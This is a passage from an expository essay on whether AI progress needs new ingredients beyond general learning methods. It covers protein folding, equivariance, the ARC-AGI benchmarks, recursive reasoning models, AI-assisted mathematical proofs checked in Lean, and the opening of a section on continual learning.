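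SimpleFold also depends on its predecessors for data. Its largest version trained on about 8.7 million structures, of which about 160,000, or less than 2%, came from experiments. The rest were predictions, mostly from public collections of AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold output. In a test with a smaller version, accuracy tended to improve as the team added more of these predictions. SimpleFold therefore shows that a network without built-in geometry can reach good accuracy once other programs have produced millions of examples, but not that anyone could have trained such a network on the experimental structures available in 2018.

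A more controlled comparison favours keeping some of the geometry. Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues trained three designs, each at three sizes, within Boltz-1, an open system based on AlphaFold 3. The first had the full set of pair operations, the second kept triangle multiplication but dropped triangle attention, and the third was a transformer that didn't update the pair table in its main part. At the largest size, the second design matched the first's accuracy in 66% of the training time. The transformer was less accurate than the second design at every size with the same training time, even though the team had tuned it to be as strong as possible.

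Triangle multiplication also runs efficiently on graphics processors. Other developers are now trimming or enlarging this built-in structure, but still keep it. *Protenix-Mini+* (2025) reduces the computation it needs, and finds a good balance of accuracy and speed with 16 pair-processing blocks instead of 48. *SeedFold* (2025) scales it up, and identifies the length of the lists in the pair table as the main limit on current models.

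### A controlled test of equivariance

The structure module's treatment of rotation is an example of equivariance. A network *f* is equivariant if *f*(*g* · *x*) = *g* · *f*(*x*) for every input *x* and every transformation *g* of a given kind, such as a rotation. Suppose a rotation-equivariant network predicts that a ball at (1, 0) will move to (2, 0). If the scene is rotated by 90 degrees, the network must predict that the ball, now at (0, 1), will move to (0, 2). A network without this property could get the first case right and the second wrong. Convolution is equivariant in roughly the same way to sideways shifts of an image.

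Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested whether equivariance still helps when data and compute are plentiful. They simulated three to ten rigid objects falling and colliding. Given the objects' positions at two moments, a network had to predict their positions at the next. They compared an ordinary transformer with one that is equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections, training them with 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations.

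With practically unlimited data, the equivariant network had about half the ordinary transformer's error at every compute budget. The transformer's error fell in proportion to *C*^−0.268, where *C* is compute, so it would need about 2^(1/0.268), or 13, times as much compute to halve its error. If compute per dollar doubles every two years, the same money would buy that much compute after about seven and a half years.

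It is unclear whether this lead would last. The equivariant network's fitted exponent was −0.236, slightly less steep than the other network's. Taken literally, the two curves imply that its compute-equivalent gain shrinks from about 21 at the smallest budget to about 9 at the largest. But the exponents' uncertainty ranges overlap, so the gain may be constant. The lead may also be much smaller in practice, because the researchers counted idealised operations. Two networks with the same count could differ by up to a factor of ten in training time, and the equivariant one used its hardware less efficiently.

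The researchers also fixed the compute at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the amount of data. The equivariant network's lead was much larger with few examples. They then tried data augmentation, giving the ordinary network a newly rotated, shifted or reflected copy of each example every time it came up. With augmentation, the ordinary network did as well as the equivariant one after thousands of passes through a small data set. When data were so plentiful that the network saw each example only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network kept its advantage.

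Even the ordinary transformer had some built-in structure, because Brehmer and colleagues designed both networks so that each object moves as one rigid piece. This improved the results substantially in early trials. They also caution that they studied a single simulated task, with far less compute than the largest language models use.

### When built-in structure pays

These results suggest that built-in structure is most useful when data are scarce and the built-in fact is exactly true. AlphaFold 2 met both conditions. It had about 100,000 known proteins to learn from, and the triangle rule holds for every one of them. Exactness keeps a built-in fact from becoming a handicap as data grow. Convolution's assumption about nearby pixels is only roughly true, and it became a handicap with more data. The laws of motion are the same in every direction, and equivariance still helped Brehmer's network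 when data were unlimited. Designers have to be careful with reflection, because the mirror image of a protein is a different molecule, and a network that treated the two as equivalent would have a false fact built in.

However, the removals show that an exact fact may not be worth building in if it is easy to teach. Rotational symmetry is as exact as the triangle rule, yet AlphaFold 3's designers stopped building it in and still improved accuracy. They could rotate each known structure to create more correct examples without running experiments. No similar method provides the relations between distant residues in an unsolved protein, which may be why most designers have kept the pair table.

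The alignments don't fit the condition as well. Related proteins usually have similar shapes, but not always, and some proteins have few or no known relatives. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that language models tend to do better than alignments on such proteins. Alignments are valuable because they add data about how similar proteins have evolved. Designers had to know that these data were relevant, but the network learned how to use them.

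AlphaFold 2 also helped end the scarcity of structures by predicting millions that others could train on, which makes it hard to say how many years its built-in knowledge saved. The calculation from compute-equivalent gains assumes that a general method could catch up by using more compute, but cheaper chips don't make laboratories solve structures faster. Without AlphaFold 2, a general method might have had to wait for more experiments or for a better way to learn from sequences alone. Yet the field did not have to wait for a theory of folding. The triangle rule is ancient, biologists already used correlated mutations, and attention came from language processing. The remaining work was to combine them in a network that could learn from the available structures.

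## The ARC-AGI tests

In November 2019, eight months after Sutton's essay, François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published a test of an ability that he thought scaling alone would not produce. He called it the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and it is now known as ARC-AGI-1 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Neural networks were already very good at tasks that developers could train them for, but each of the test's small visual puzzles has its own rule, which developers can't train a system on in advance.

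### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that skill at a known task doesn't show intelligence, because developers can produce that skill by building in knowledge or adding training data. He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from that experience. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. By this standard, AlphaZero's chess is less impressive than its results suggest, because it played 44 million games to reach that level.

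Chollet defines the difficulty of generalising using algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Let *T* be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the practice examples, and *S* the shortest that does well enough on the test. The difficulty is

*H*(*S* | *T*) / *H*(*S*)

where *H*(*S*) is the length of *S*, and *H*(*S* | *T*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *S* when given *T*. If *S* is 400 bits long and it takes 300 bits to get from *T* to *S*, the difficulty is 0.75. If *T* already passes the test, the difficulty is 0. No general procedure can find the shortest program, so nobody scores ARC-AGI-1 with this formula. The score is simply the share of puzzles solved.

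Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, usually three, and the solver gets two attempts to produce the output for a new input. The invented example below is much easier than most real puzzles. Numbers stand for colours, 0 is the background, and slashes separate the rows.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 3 3 0 / 3 0 0 / 0 0 5 | 5 5 0 / 5 0 0 / 0 0 0 |
| Example 2 | 2 0 0 / 0 0 8 / 0 8 8 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 2 / 0 2 2 |
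| Test | 6 6 6 / 0 0 0 / 0 7 0 | ? |

The rule "turn 3 into 5" fits the larger object in the first example but doesn't explain the second. In both examples, the larger object takes the colour of the single cell, and the single cell disappears. The answer is therefore 7 7 7 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0. To find it, a solver has to see the coloured cells as objects and compare their sizes, but doesn't need language or facts about the world.

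### The ingredients Chollet proposed

Chollet designed the puzzles around "Core Knowledge", a theory in developmental psychology that people are born with basic assumptions about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. He directly disagrees with Sutton by arguing that general AI systems should have these assumptions hard-coded.

Chollet also favoured program synthesis, in which a system writes a new program for each task. A network trained in the usual way needs many examples, and each puzzle supplies only about three. A program can express a rule exactly, and the system can check it on the example pairs before answering. But there are too many possible programs to try. With 100 building blocks, there are 100⁵, or 10 billion, five-step programs. Chollet therefore wanted a neural network to suggest which programs to try. If it narrowed each step to five plausible blocks,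 only 5⁵, or 3,125, programs would remain. AlphaGo's policy network had narrowed the choice of moves in a similar way.

The first results fit his view. In a public contest in 2020, the winning program searched through combinations of hand-written operations and solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, while GPT-3 scored 0%.

### Scores from 2020 to 2026

Two people who tried the original hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%. Language models took about five years to come close. Chollet and the ARC Prize foundation, which he co-founded, have since released two harder tests.

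| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | May 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 preview | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 preview, 172 times the compute | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 31% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
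| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best model at launch, as rescored | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The jump in December 2024 came from reasoning at answer time. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, and developers use reinforcement learning to reward chains that lead to correct answers. This lets the model use more compute on a harder question. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, used 96 tokens of reasoning on one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, while Google's more thorough Deep Think version used 138,000 on the same puzzle.

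ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* notes that OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on the public training puzzles, and that the o3 it later released was a different version. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, the cheaper setting cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. The other setting used 7.4 more doublings of compute, which roughly halved the share of wrong answers on the hidden puzzles. If the price rose in proportion to compute, that setting cost nearly $2,900 a puzzle.

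ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but used harder puzzles, each of which at least two members of the public had solved. Progress came partly from better models and partly from harnesses, the software around a model that controls what it sees, what it remembers and how often it can try. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe a harness from the company Poetiq that repeatedly had Gemini 3 Pro improve its solutions. The harness raised the score from 31% to 54%, and the cost from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle. In their own contest, which limited compute, the best entry scored 24% at $0.20 a puzzle.

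Some researchers still treated the puzzles' difficulty as evidence of a missing ingredient. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) cites the "persistent difficulty" of ARC for large neural networks to support its view that their designs lack systematic, compositional structure. Four months later, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 92.5% of ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues had been more careful in January, writing that engineering was now the main obstacle to high accuracy on the first two tests and that only high efficiency still required new science.

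They also warned that these models' reasoning depends on how well the training data cover a subject. A hidden set of puzzles stops a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train on large numbers of similar puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) suggests that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. High scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are therefore good evidence that models have overcome a particular barrier, but weaker evidence that they now learn any new task as easily as people do.

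### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and reach it. The score measures action efficiency, the number of moves a player needs in a game it has never seen. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) counts the test as beaten when an AI system matches human action efficiency, averaged over all the private games.

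ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results from September 2026 for the same model, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

- The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model can write notes and carry them forward, but it has to decide what is worth keeping.
- The Provider Adapter harness uses context-management features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

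The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best score on the Standard one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which did far better when it could retain its reasoning and compact its conversations.

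News reports nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW points out the mistake and admits making it too. The fair comparison is 7.8% with 62.7%. The 99.9% is still a real result, since nobody told Astra the rules of the games, but Astra benefited from a better memory system. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness as well.

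Astra's efficiency surprised the designers. About 500 members of the public had played the games, and the baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who finished it. On the Provider Adapter harness at maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that a model might need substantially more exploration than a person even in the games it solved, but this prediction failed within six months.

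However, action efficiency counts only the experience a player gains inside the game. Chollet's definition also counts earlier experience, and Astra had an enormous amount of training before it played, so its low number of moves doesn't show that it turns experience into skill as efficiently as a person does. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggesting that people may one day look back on Astra as the first AGI. ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

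### Was reasoning at answer time the missing ingredient?

A supporter of Sutton can describe these results as another win for learning and search. Developers trained a general network on text, rewarded it for correct answers, and let it use more compute on each question. They didn't hard-code Core Knowledge into the successful models or give them a special language for writing puzzle solutions. A small result from the first round of the public ARC-AGI-3 contest fits this description. According to ARC Prize, one prize-winning entry had its best run with all its extra components switched off.

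A supporter of the missing-ingredient claim can point to the years before o3. Between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4o in 2024, scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose by only five percentage points, while the training compute of leading models grew about 600-fold, based on the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI reports. At that rate of improvement, the test would have lasted for decades. Scores rose quickly only after researchers changed their method and found a way to train models to reason.

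Chollet took the second view. He had argued that language models contain many useful small programs but can't recombine them into a new one for a new task. *Merry Christmas from OpenAI* quotes what he wrote after seeing o3's results: "LLMs have long lacked this feature. The o series of models fixes that." He regards a chain of thought as a program written in ordinary language. OpenAI had not published the details of o3, but he guessed that it searched through many such programs with the help of a second model that judged them.

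Chollet also explained how o3 differed from what he had meant by program synthesis. A computer can run a symbolic program and check its output, but only another model can follow and judge the instructions in a chain of thought. By January 2026, he and colleagues ranked the invention and scaling of this kind of reasoning alongside that of the transformer, but added that "we still need new ideas", such as ways to separate reasoning from knowledge.

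His general claim has held up better than his specific proposals. Training larger models on more text was not enough to solve ARC-AGI-1 in the years when people tried it, so he was right that something was missing. But the models needed neither hard-coded Core Knowledge nor a separate engine for writing symbolic programs. Astra developed some symbolic methods by itself. In its notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games, it used a compact algebraic shorthand for objects, controls and plans, and when another harness let it run code, it wrote its own maze solvers and planners. People did not design this notation for the task, as they did the symbolic proof checkers used in mathematics.

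Reasoning at answer time is also a general method in Sutton's sense. It combines language models, reinforcement learning and repeated attempts, all of which already existed. Rival laboratories had similar models within months. About five years passed between when ARC-AGI-1 was published and o3's result. A forecaster who said in 2019 that the puzzles required a new idea would have been right, but it would have been a mistake to add decades to a timeline for that reason.

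The remaining part of Chollet's case is about efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy on the puzzles can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. Cheaper compute makes an inefficient system affordable, but it doesn't make the system a better learner by Chollet's definition. Efficient learning matters most for tasks where experience is scarce, as it was for protein structures.

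### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) also tested a brain-inspired design, HRM, on the ARC puzzles. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, they call chains of thought a "crutch" and propose that a network should reason in its internal state instead of in words. HRM has two modules that imitate brain regions working at different speeds.

1. The fast module updates its state twice, using the puzzle and the current state of the slow module.
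2. The slow module then updates its own state once, using the fast module's result.
3. After two such cycles, the network produces an answer.
4. An outer loop feeds the final states back in for another attempt. During training, a learned signal decides when to stop, after at most 16 attempts.

Wang and colleagues also chose a training method they considered more plausible for a brain. HRM traces an error back only through the last step of each module, instead of running backpropagation through every step, and a brain might manage this with local signals. After training, the slow module's activity varied along about three times as many independent dimensions as the fast module's, similar to a ratio of 2.25 between areas of the mouse cortex. The researchers acknowledge that this resemblance is only a correlation.

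HRM had 27 million weights and trained on about 1,000 puzzles and altered copies of them. It scored 40.3% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's much larger o3-mini. A transformer of HRM's size scored 21%. But Wang and colleagues' transformer lacked both HRM's two-speed design and its repeated attempts, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* first confirmed that HRM did well for its size, scoring 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, though only 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The team then changed one part at a time and tested each version on the public puzzles.

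| Change | Effect on the ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer of the same size instead of the two modules | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Two passes through the outer loop instead of one | 13 points higher |
| Eight passes instead of one | About twice as high |
| Training only on the example pairs of the evaluation puzzles | 31% instead of 41% |
| 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost unchanged |

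The two-speed design therefore contributed little, and some of its small advantage may have come from the extra compute it used. The outer loop mattered much more, mainly during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes did over 15 points better than one trained without refinement, even when both answered in a single pass.

Training on the example pairs from the evaluation puzzles was also important, though HRM never saw the test answers. When it answered, it received a label for the puzzle instead of the examples, so it could not attempt a puzzle missing from its training. ARC Prize describes this as using training to write a small program for each puzzle into the network's weights. This is loosely program synthesis again, but it makes HRM a poor model of how a person works out a new puzzle.

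Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, then removed most of HRM's brain-inspired parts. Her Tiny Recursive Model is a single two-layer network with 7 million weights. It keeps a current answer and a separate scratchpad, updates the scratchpad several times, and then revises the answer. It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40.3% and 5.0% for HRM.

Her ablations used hard Sudoku puzzles, of which the full model solved 87.4%. It solved 82.4% with two separate networks instead of one, 71.9% without the scratchpad, and only 56.5% with HRM's shortcut for tracing errors. That shortcut, which Wang and colleagues had defended as biologically plausible, was the most harmful part she tested. Larger networks did worse, which she attributes to having only 1,000 training puzzles. The model's small size may therefore be an advantage only when data are this scarce.

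Researchers disagree about how far such results generalise. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) examines whether the model reasons or mainly benefits from its puzzle labels and the extra computation it uses when answering. Others have applied the approach to language. *Mimir* (2026) describes a language model that keeps HRM's fast and slow modules and has 1.38 billion weights, not counting those that represent words. It classifies the design as a looped transformer, a network that applies the same layers repeatedly.

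Repeated refinement may well prove valuable for large models. ARC Prize notes its similarity to the Universal Transformer, a 2018 design that most language model developers did not adopt, so refinement is arguably a neglected ingredient. But the evidence supports the refinement loop much more than the analogy with the brain, and the loop is another general way to use more compute.

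## Mathematical proof

Mathematics is a harder test for neural networks than the ARC puzzles because one false step invalidates a proof, while a system can still score 90% on ARC with some wrong answers. Some researchers think that networks cannot reason reliably without a symbolic component, which applies exact rules to explicit statements.

### The case for a symbolic component

Gary Marcus, who defended Cyc's approach with Lenat, is the best-known advocate of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbol manipulation. A symbolic program can store a rule with a variable, such as "for any *x*, return *x*", and apply it to every input. A network adjusts its weights to fit examples and may not learn the rule. In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus described simple networks that learned to copy binary numbers from only even examples, which all end in 0. Given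 an odd number, they got the last digit wrong, whereas people who see the same examples usually copy the whole number. In *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need*, Marcus recalls urging the field in 2020 to work on neurosymbolic AI and models of the world.

Four DeepMind researchers argue in *Beyond Statistical Learning* that reliable reasoning requires exact learning, which means being right on every input. They prove that learning a task exactly can take enormously more random examples than learning to be right on average, even when the task is simple.

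Suppose a system must learn to compare two binary numbers of *m* digits each, and the correct rule is either "the first is larger" or "the first is at least as large". These rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens with probability 2^−*m* for random pairs. With 50 digits, that is about one pair in 10¹⁵. Any learner that sees fewer than 2⁴⁹ (563 trillion) random examples of that length has, for at least one of the two rules, at least a one-in-four chance of failing to identify it. A learner with an excellent average score may therefore still have the wrong rule.

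This proof shows that random examples are a poor way to teach an exact rule. It covers every learner that depends on random examples, including a symbolic one, so it does not show that a reasoner needs internal symbols. A teacher can remove the difficulty by including a few pairs of equal numbers. The researchers also prove that for one standard type of learner, 202 well-chosen examples are always enough to teach a rule of this kind for 50-digit numbers.

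Another remedy is to teach the model the intermediate steps. The researchers trained a transformer on small logic puzzles with the deductions written out, then tested it on puzzles from a different generator. It got 99.9% of them right, far more than a version trained on answers alone.

*Beyond Statistical Learning* is also sceptical of attaching a symbolic engine to a network. Someone or something has to translate each problem into the engine's language, and learned translators make mistakes. One was right on 76% of problems of familiar kinds and 46% of problems of unfamiliar kinds. The researchers add, citing Sutton, that a language designed by people may itself limit the system. They agree with Marcus about the weakness of current networks but only partly about how to fix it.

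### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

Two DeepMind systems from 2024 gave the neurosymbolic view its best evidence. AlphaGeometry combined a language model with a symbolic engine for plane geometry.

1. The engine applies fixed rules to the known facts until it reaches the goal or can derive nothing new.
2. If the engine gets stuck, the language model proposes an extra point or line.
3. The engine starts again with the larger diagram.

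For example, to prove that the angles at *B* and *C* are equal in a triangle *ABC* with *AB* = *AC*, the model might add *D*, the midpoint of *BC*. The triangles *ABD* and *ACD* then have three matching sides, so the engine can deduce that their angles match too. DeepMind trained the model on 100 million artificial examples, which it made by generating random diagrams and having the engine derive facts about them. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, while the best earlier program had solved 10.

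AlphaProof worked in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of code called the kernel verifies each proof from basic logical axioms. AlphaProof's network proposed a step, and Lean either rejected it or returned what remained to be proved. A tree search explored the promising steps, and completed proofs became training data, much as in AlphaZero.

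To get enough practice problems, DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems into Lean, usually in many versions. Bad translations did little harm, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove a misstated problem. For the hardest contest problems, AlphaProof also trained on variants of each one.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the six and a new version of AlphaGeometry solved one. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, which is a silver-medal score and one point short of gold. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. Because Lean checks AlphaProof's proofs, a poor network makes the system slower but cannot make it accept a false proof.

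### Gold medals in ordinary prose

A year later, general language models did better without Lean. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, within the time limit and in ordinary English, and scored 35 points, exactly enough for gold. The contest's own graders marked Google's solutions, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. *OpenAI’s gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes Alexander Wei, one of the developers, describing the model as a next-word predictor with "no tools no nothing". OpenAI's model gave no answer to the sixth problem, which Scientific American presents as progress, since earlier models tended to invent a false proof.

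Harmonic's Aristotle also solved five problems, with proofs checked in Lean. A symbolic component was therefore one way to reach gold, but not the only one. However, Wei's description covers only the model during the contest and doesn't rule out that formal checkers helped train it.

### Open problems in 2026

Proofs of new theorems are harder to judge, because nobody has an answer key. In February 2026 OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, experts' feedback suggested that at least five were correct, but one that OpenAI had been confident about was wrong.

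In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model that had no training specifically for mathematics and no system for searching through proof strategies. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a paper explaining it.

An early version of Astra then produced ten results on long-standing problems, which OpenAI published in August. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's account that the model first found the arguments, using about $2,000 worth of tokens in total. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model translated the proofs into Lean only after that.

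On 8 September OpenAI announced that a newer, unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same model, covering 372 groups of results. Each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so the claimed results cover roughly 9% of them. They found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI warned that results without one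 might contain errors.

Some of the manuscripts contained errors. OpenAI withdrew three within a day because one had a wrong sign in an argument that the other two relied on. It revised another fourteen. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics.

Outside confirmation of the October results has been slow. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of them to be correct or repairable but is more worried about the majority that Lean has not checked. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. The October release is strong evidence that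 a model can find many new proofs, but the number is still uncertain.

### Checking the Riemann proof

The best-checked and most famous result is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports that it consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code without a readable paper, since written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

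Eight days earlier, Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any Lean proof from an AI system. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four.

- **Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean?** It was already in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had examined it before.
- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
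- **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's version and found that they matched.
- **Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?** Several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of these checkers processed the complete proof in under 28 minutes. Alpöge had worked on the proof with Claude for months.

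Lean can't check whether a formal statement means the same thing as the original. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0, because there are no negative natural numbers. A careless translation of a statement about subtraction can therefore be true when the original is false, and Lean's kernel will accept a valid proof of it.

Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs. If the proofs differ, a successful check in Lean provides no assurance about the written one.

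Experts can also accept a result without fully understanding its proof. OpenAI announced in October that its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical basis of particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists accepted the result in November, after checking that the Lean version corresponded to the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

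### Does Lean vindicate Marcus?

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result amazing but argues that current AI could not have achieved it alone. Alpöge guided the work throughout. He and Claude also depended on Lean, which Marcus describes as a symbolic AI system, and on Mathlib, which contains over two million lines of code that people spent years writing. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory, an impressive use of brute force that did not generalise to much else.

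He has a good case that a symbolic tool was indispensable here. Without a mechanical check, nobody would have reason to trust a 250,000-page argument from a language model, and it is hard to see how Alpöge and Claude could have kept it free of errors while they worked. This is an example of neurosymbolic AI if the term means any combination of a neural network with symbolic software.

But that definition is much broader than the claim that a reasoner must contain symbolic machinery. AlphaGeometry had such machinery, since its engine derived most of each proof using human-written geometry rules. Lean's kernel only checks whether a proposed proof is valid. Lean can complete some routine steps automatically, but it has no general strategy for finding a proof. It gave AlphaProof a result to learn from, as the rules of Go did for AlphaGo Zero.

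An external checker of this kind makes computation more useful. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving some theorem on each attempt. In 300 independent attempts, its chance of producing at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The checker picks out the correct proofs, which someone would otherwise have to find among nearly 300 wrong ones. Developers can then run the model more often, keep the proofs that pass, and train the next model on them. The repeated attempts are search and the training is learning, in Sutton's sense, and the checker gives both a dependable signal.

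The evidence that AI needs an external checker for mathematics is much stronger than the evidence that it needs an internal engine. The Olympiad models of 2025 and the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture wrote their arguments in prose, and people checked them. Astra's ten results were formalized in Lean only after the model had found them. Reliable mathematics still needs checking, whether a model or a person produces it. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a colleague posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Torres notes that readers using AI models had reported problems in the proof within about eight hours.

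Mathlib is a stronger argument for Marcus and Lenat. Like Cyc, it is a large body of knowledge that people wrote down in a formal language, and much more has been built on it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* estimates that Alpöge's 17 million lines probably exceed all the Lean code that people have written. This resembles Lenat's plan to enter knowledge by hand until a machine could add to it. But unlike the program Lenat imagined, language models had already learned a great deal of mathematics from ordinary text.

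The comparison with Deep Blue fits Lean, whose library is as specific to mathematics as Deep Blue's chips were to chess, but not Claude, which also writes software and answers questions about history. Someone who said in 2020 that reliable proofs would require symbolic software was nearly right, but Lean had existed since the early 2010s, and researchers did not need a new theory of how to merge it with a neural network. A language model can use Lean as a mathematician does, by writing code and reading the error messages.

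Marcus is more convincing when he says that formal checking is easy in mathematics and difficult elsewhere. A proof kernel can check in minutes a proof that took months to find, and the result does not depend on anyone's opinion. Software tests are nearly as quick but can miss errors. In medicine, finding out whether a proposed treatment works may take years of trials. To check tax advice with the same certainty as a proof, someone would have to formalise the tax code and then each client's affairs.

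## Learning continually from experience

The language models that proved new theorems in 2026 did not get better at mathematics by doing so, because developers freeze a model's weights before releasing it. After a year of use, a model has retained nothing from that experience except any notes that its users or software have kept.

Sutton considers this a fundamental defect. When he founded the company Oak Lab in 2026, he wrote that current deep-learning methods "need not more tweaks, but fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking", according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. Sutton, who wrote the bitter lesson, was therefore also claiming that AI is missing an ingredient, in words close to those McCarthy used in 2007.

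His ingredient is continual learning, in which a system keeps adjusting its weights while it is in use. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that finds its way around a house. If it learned only once, somebody would have to retrain it from scratch whenever the layout changed. Companies have the same problem with language models. To add a large amount of new data, they usually discard the old network and train a new one on all the data, old and new, which can cost millions of dollars.

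### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Developers can't simply keep training a finished network, because new examples tend to overwrite what it learned from old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have known about it since around 1990.

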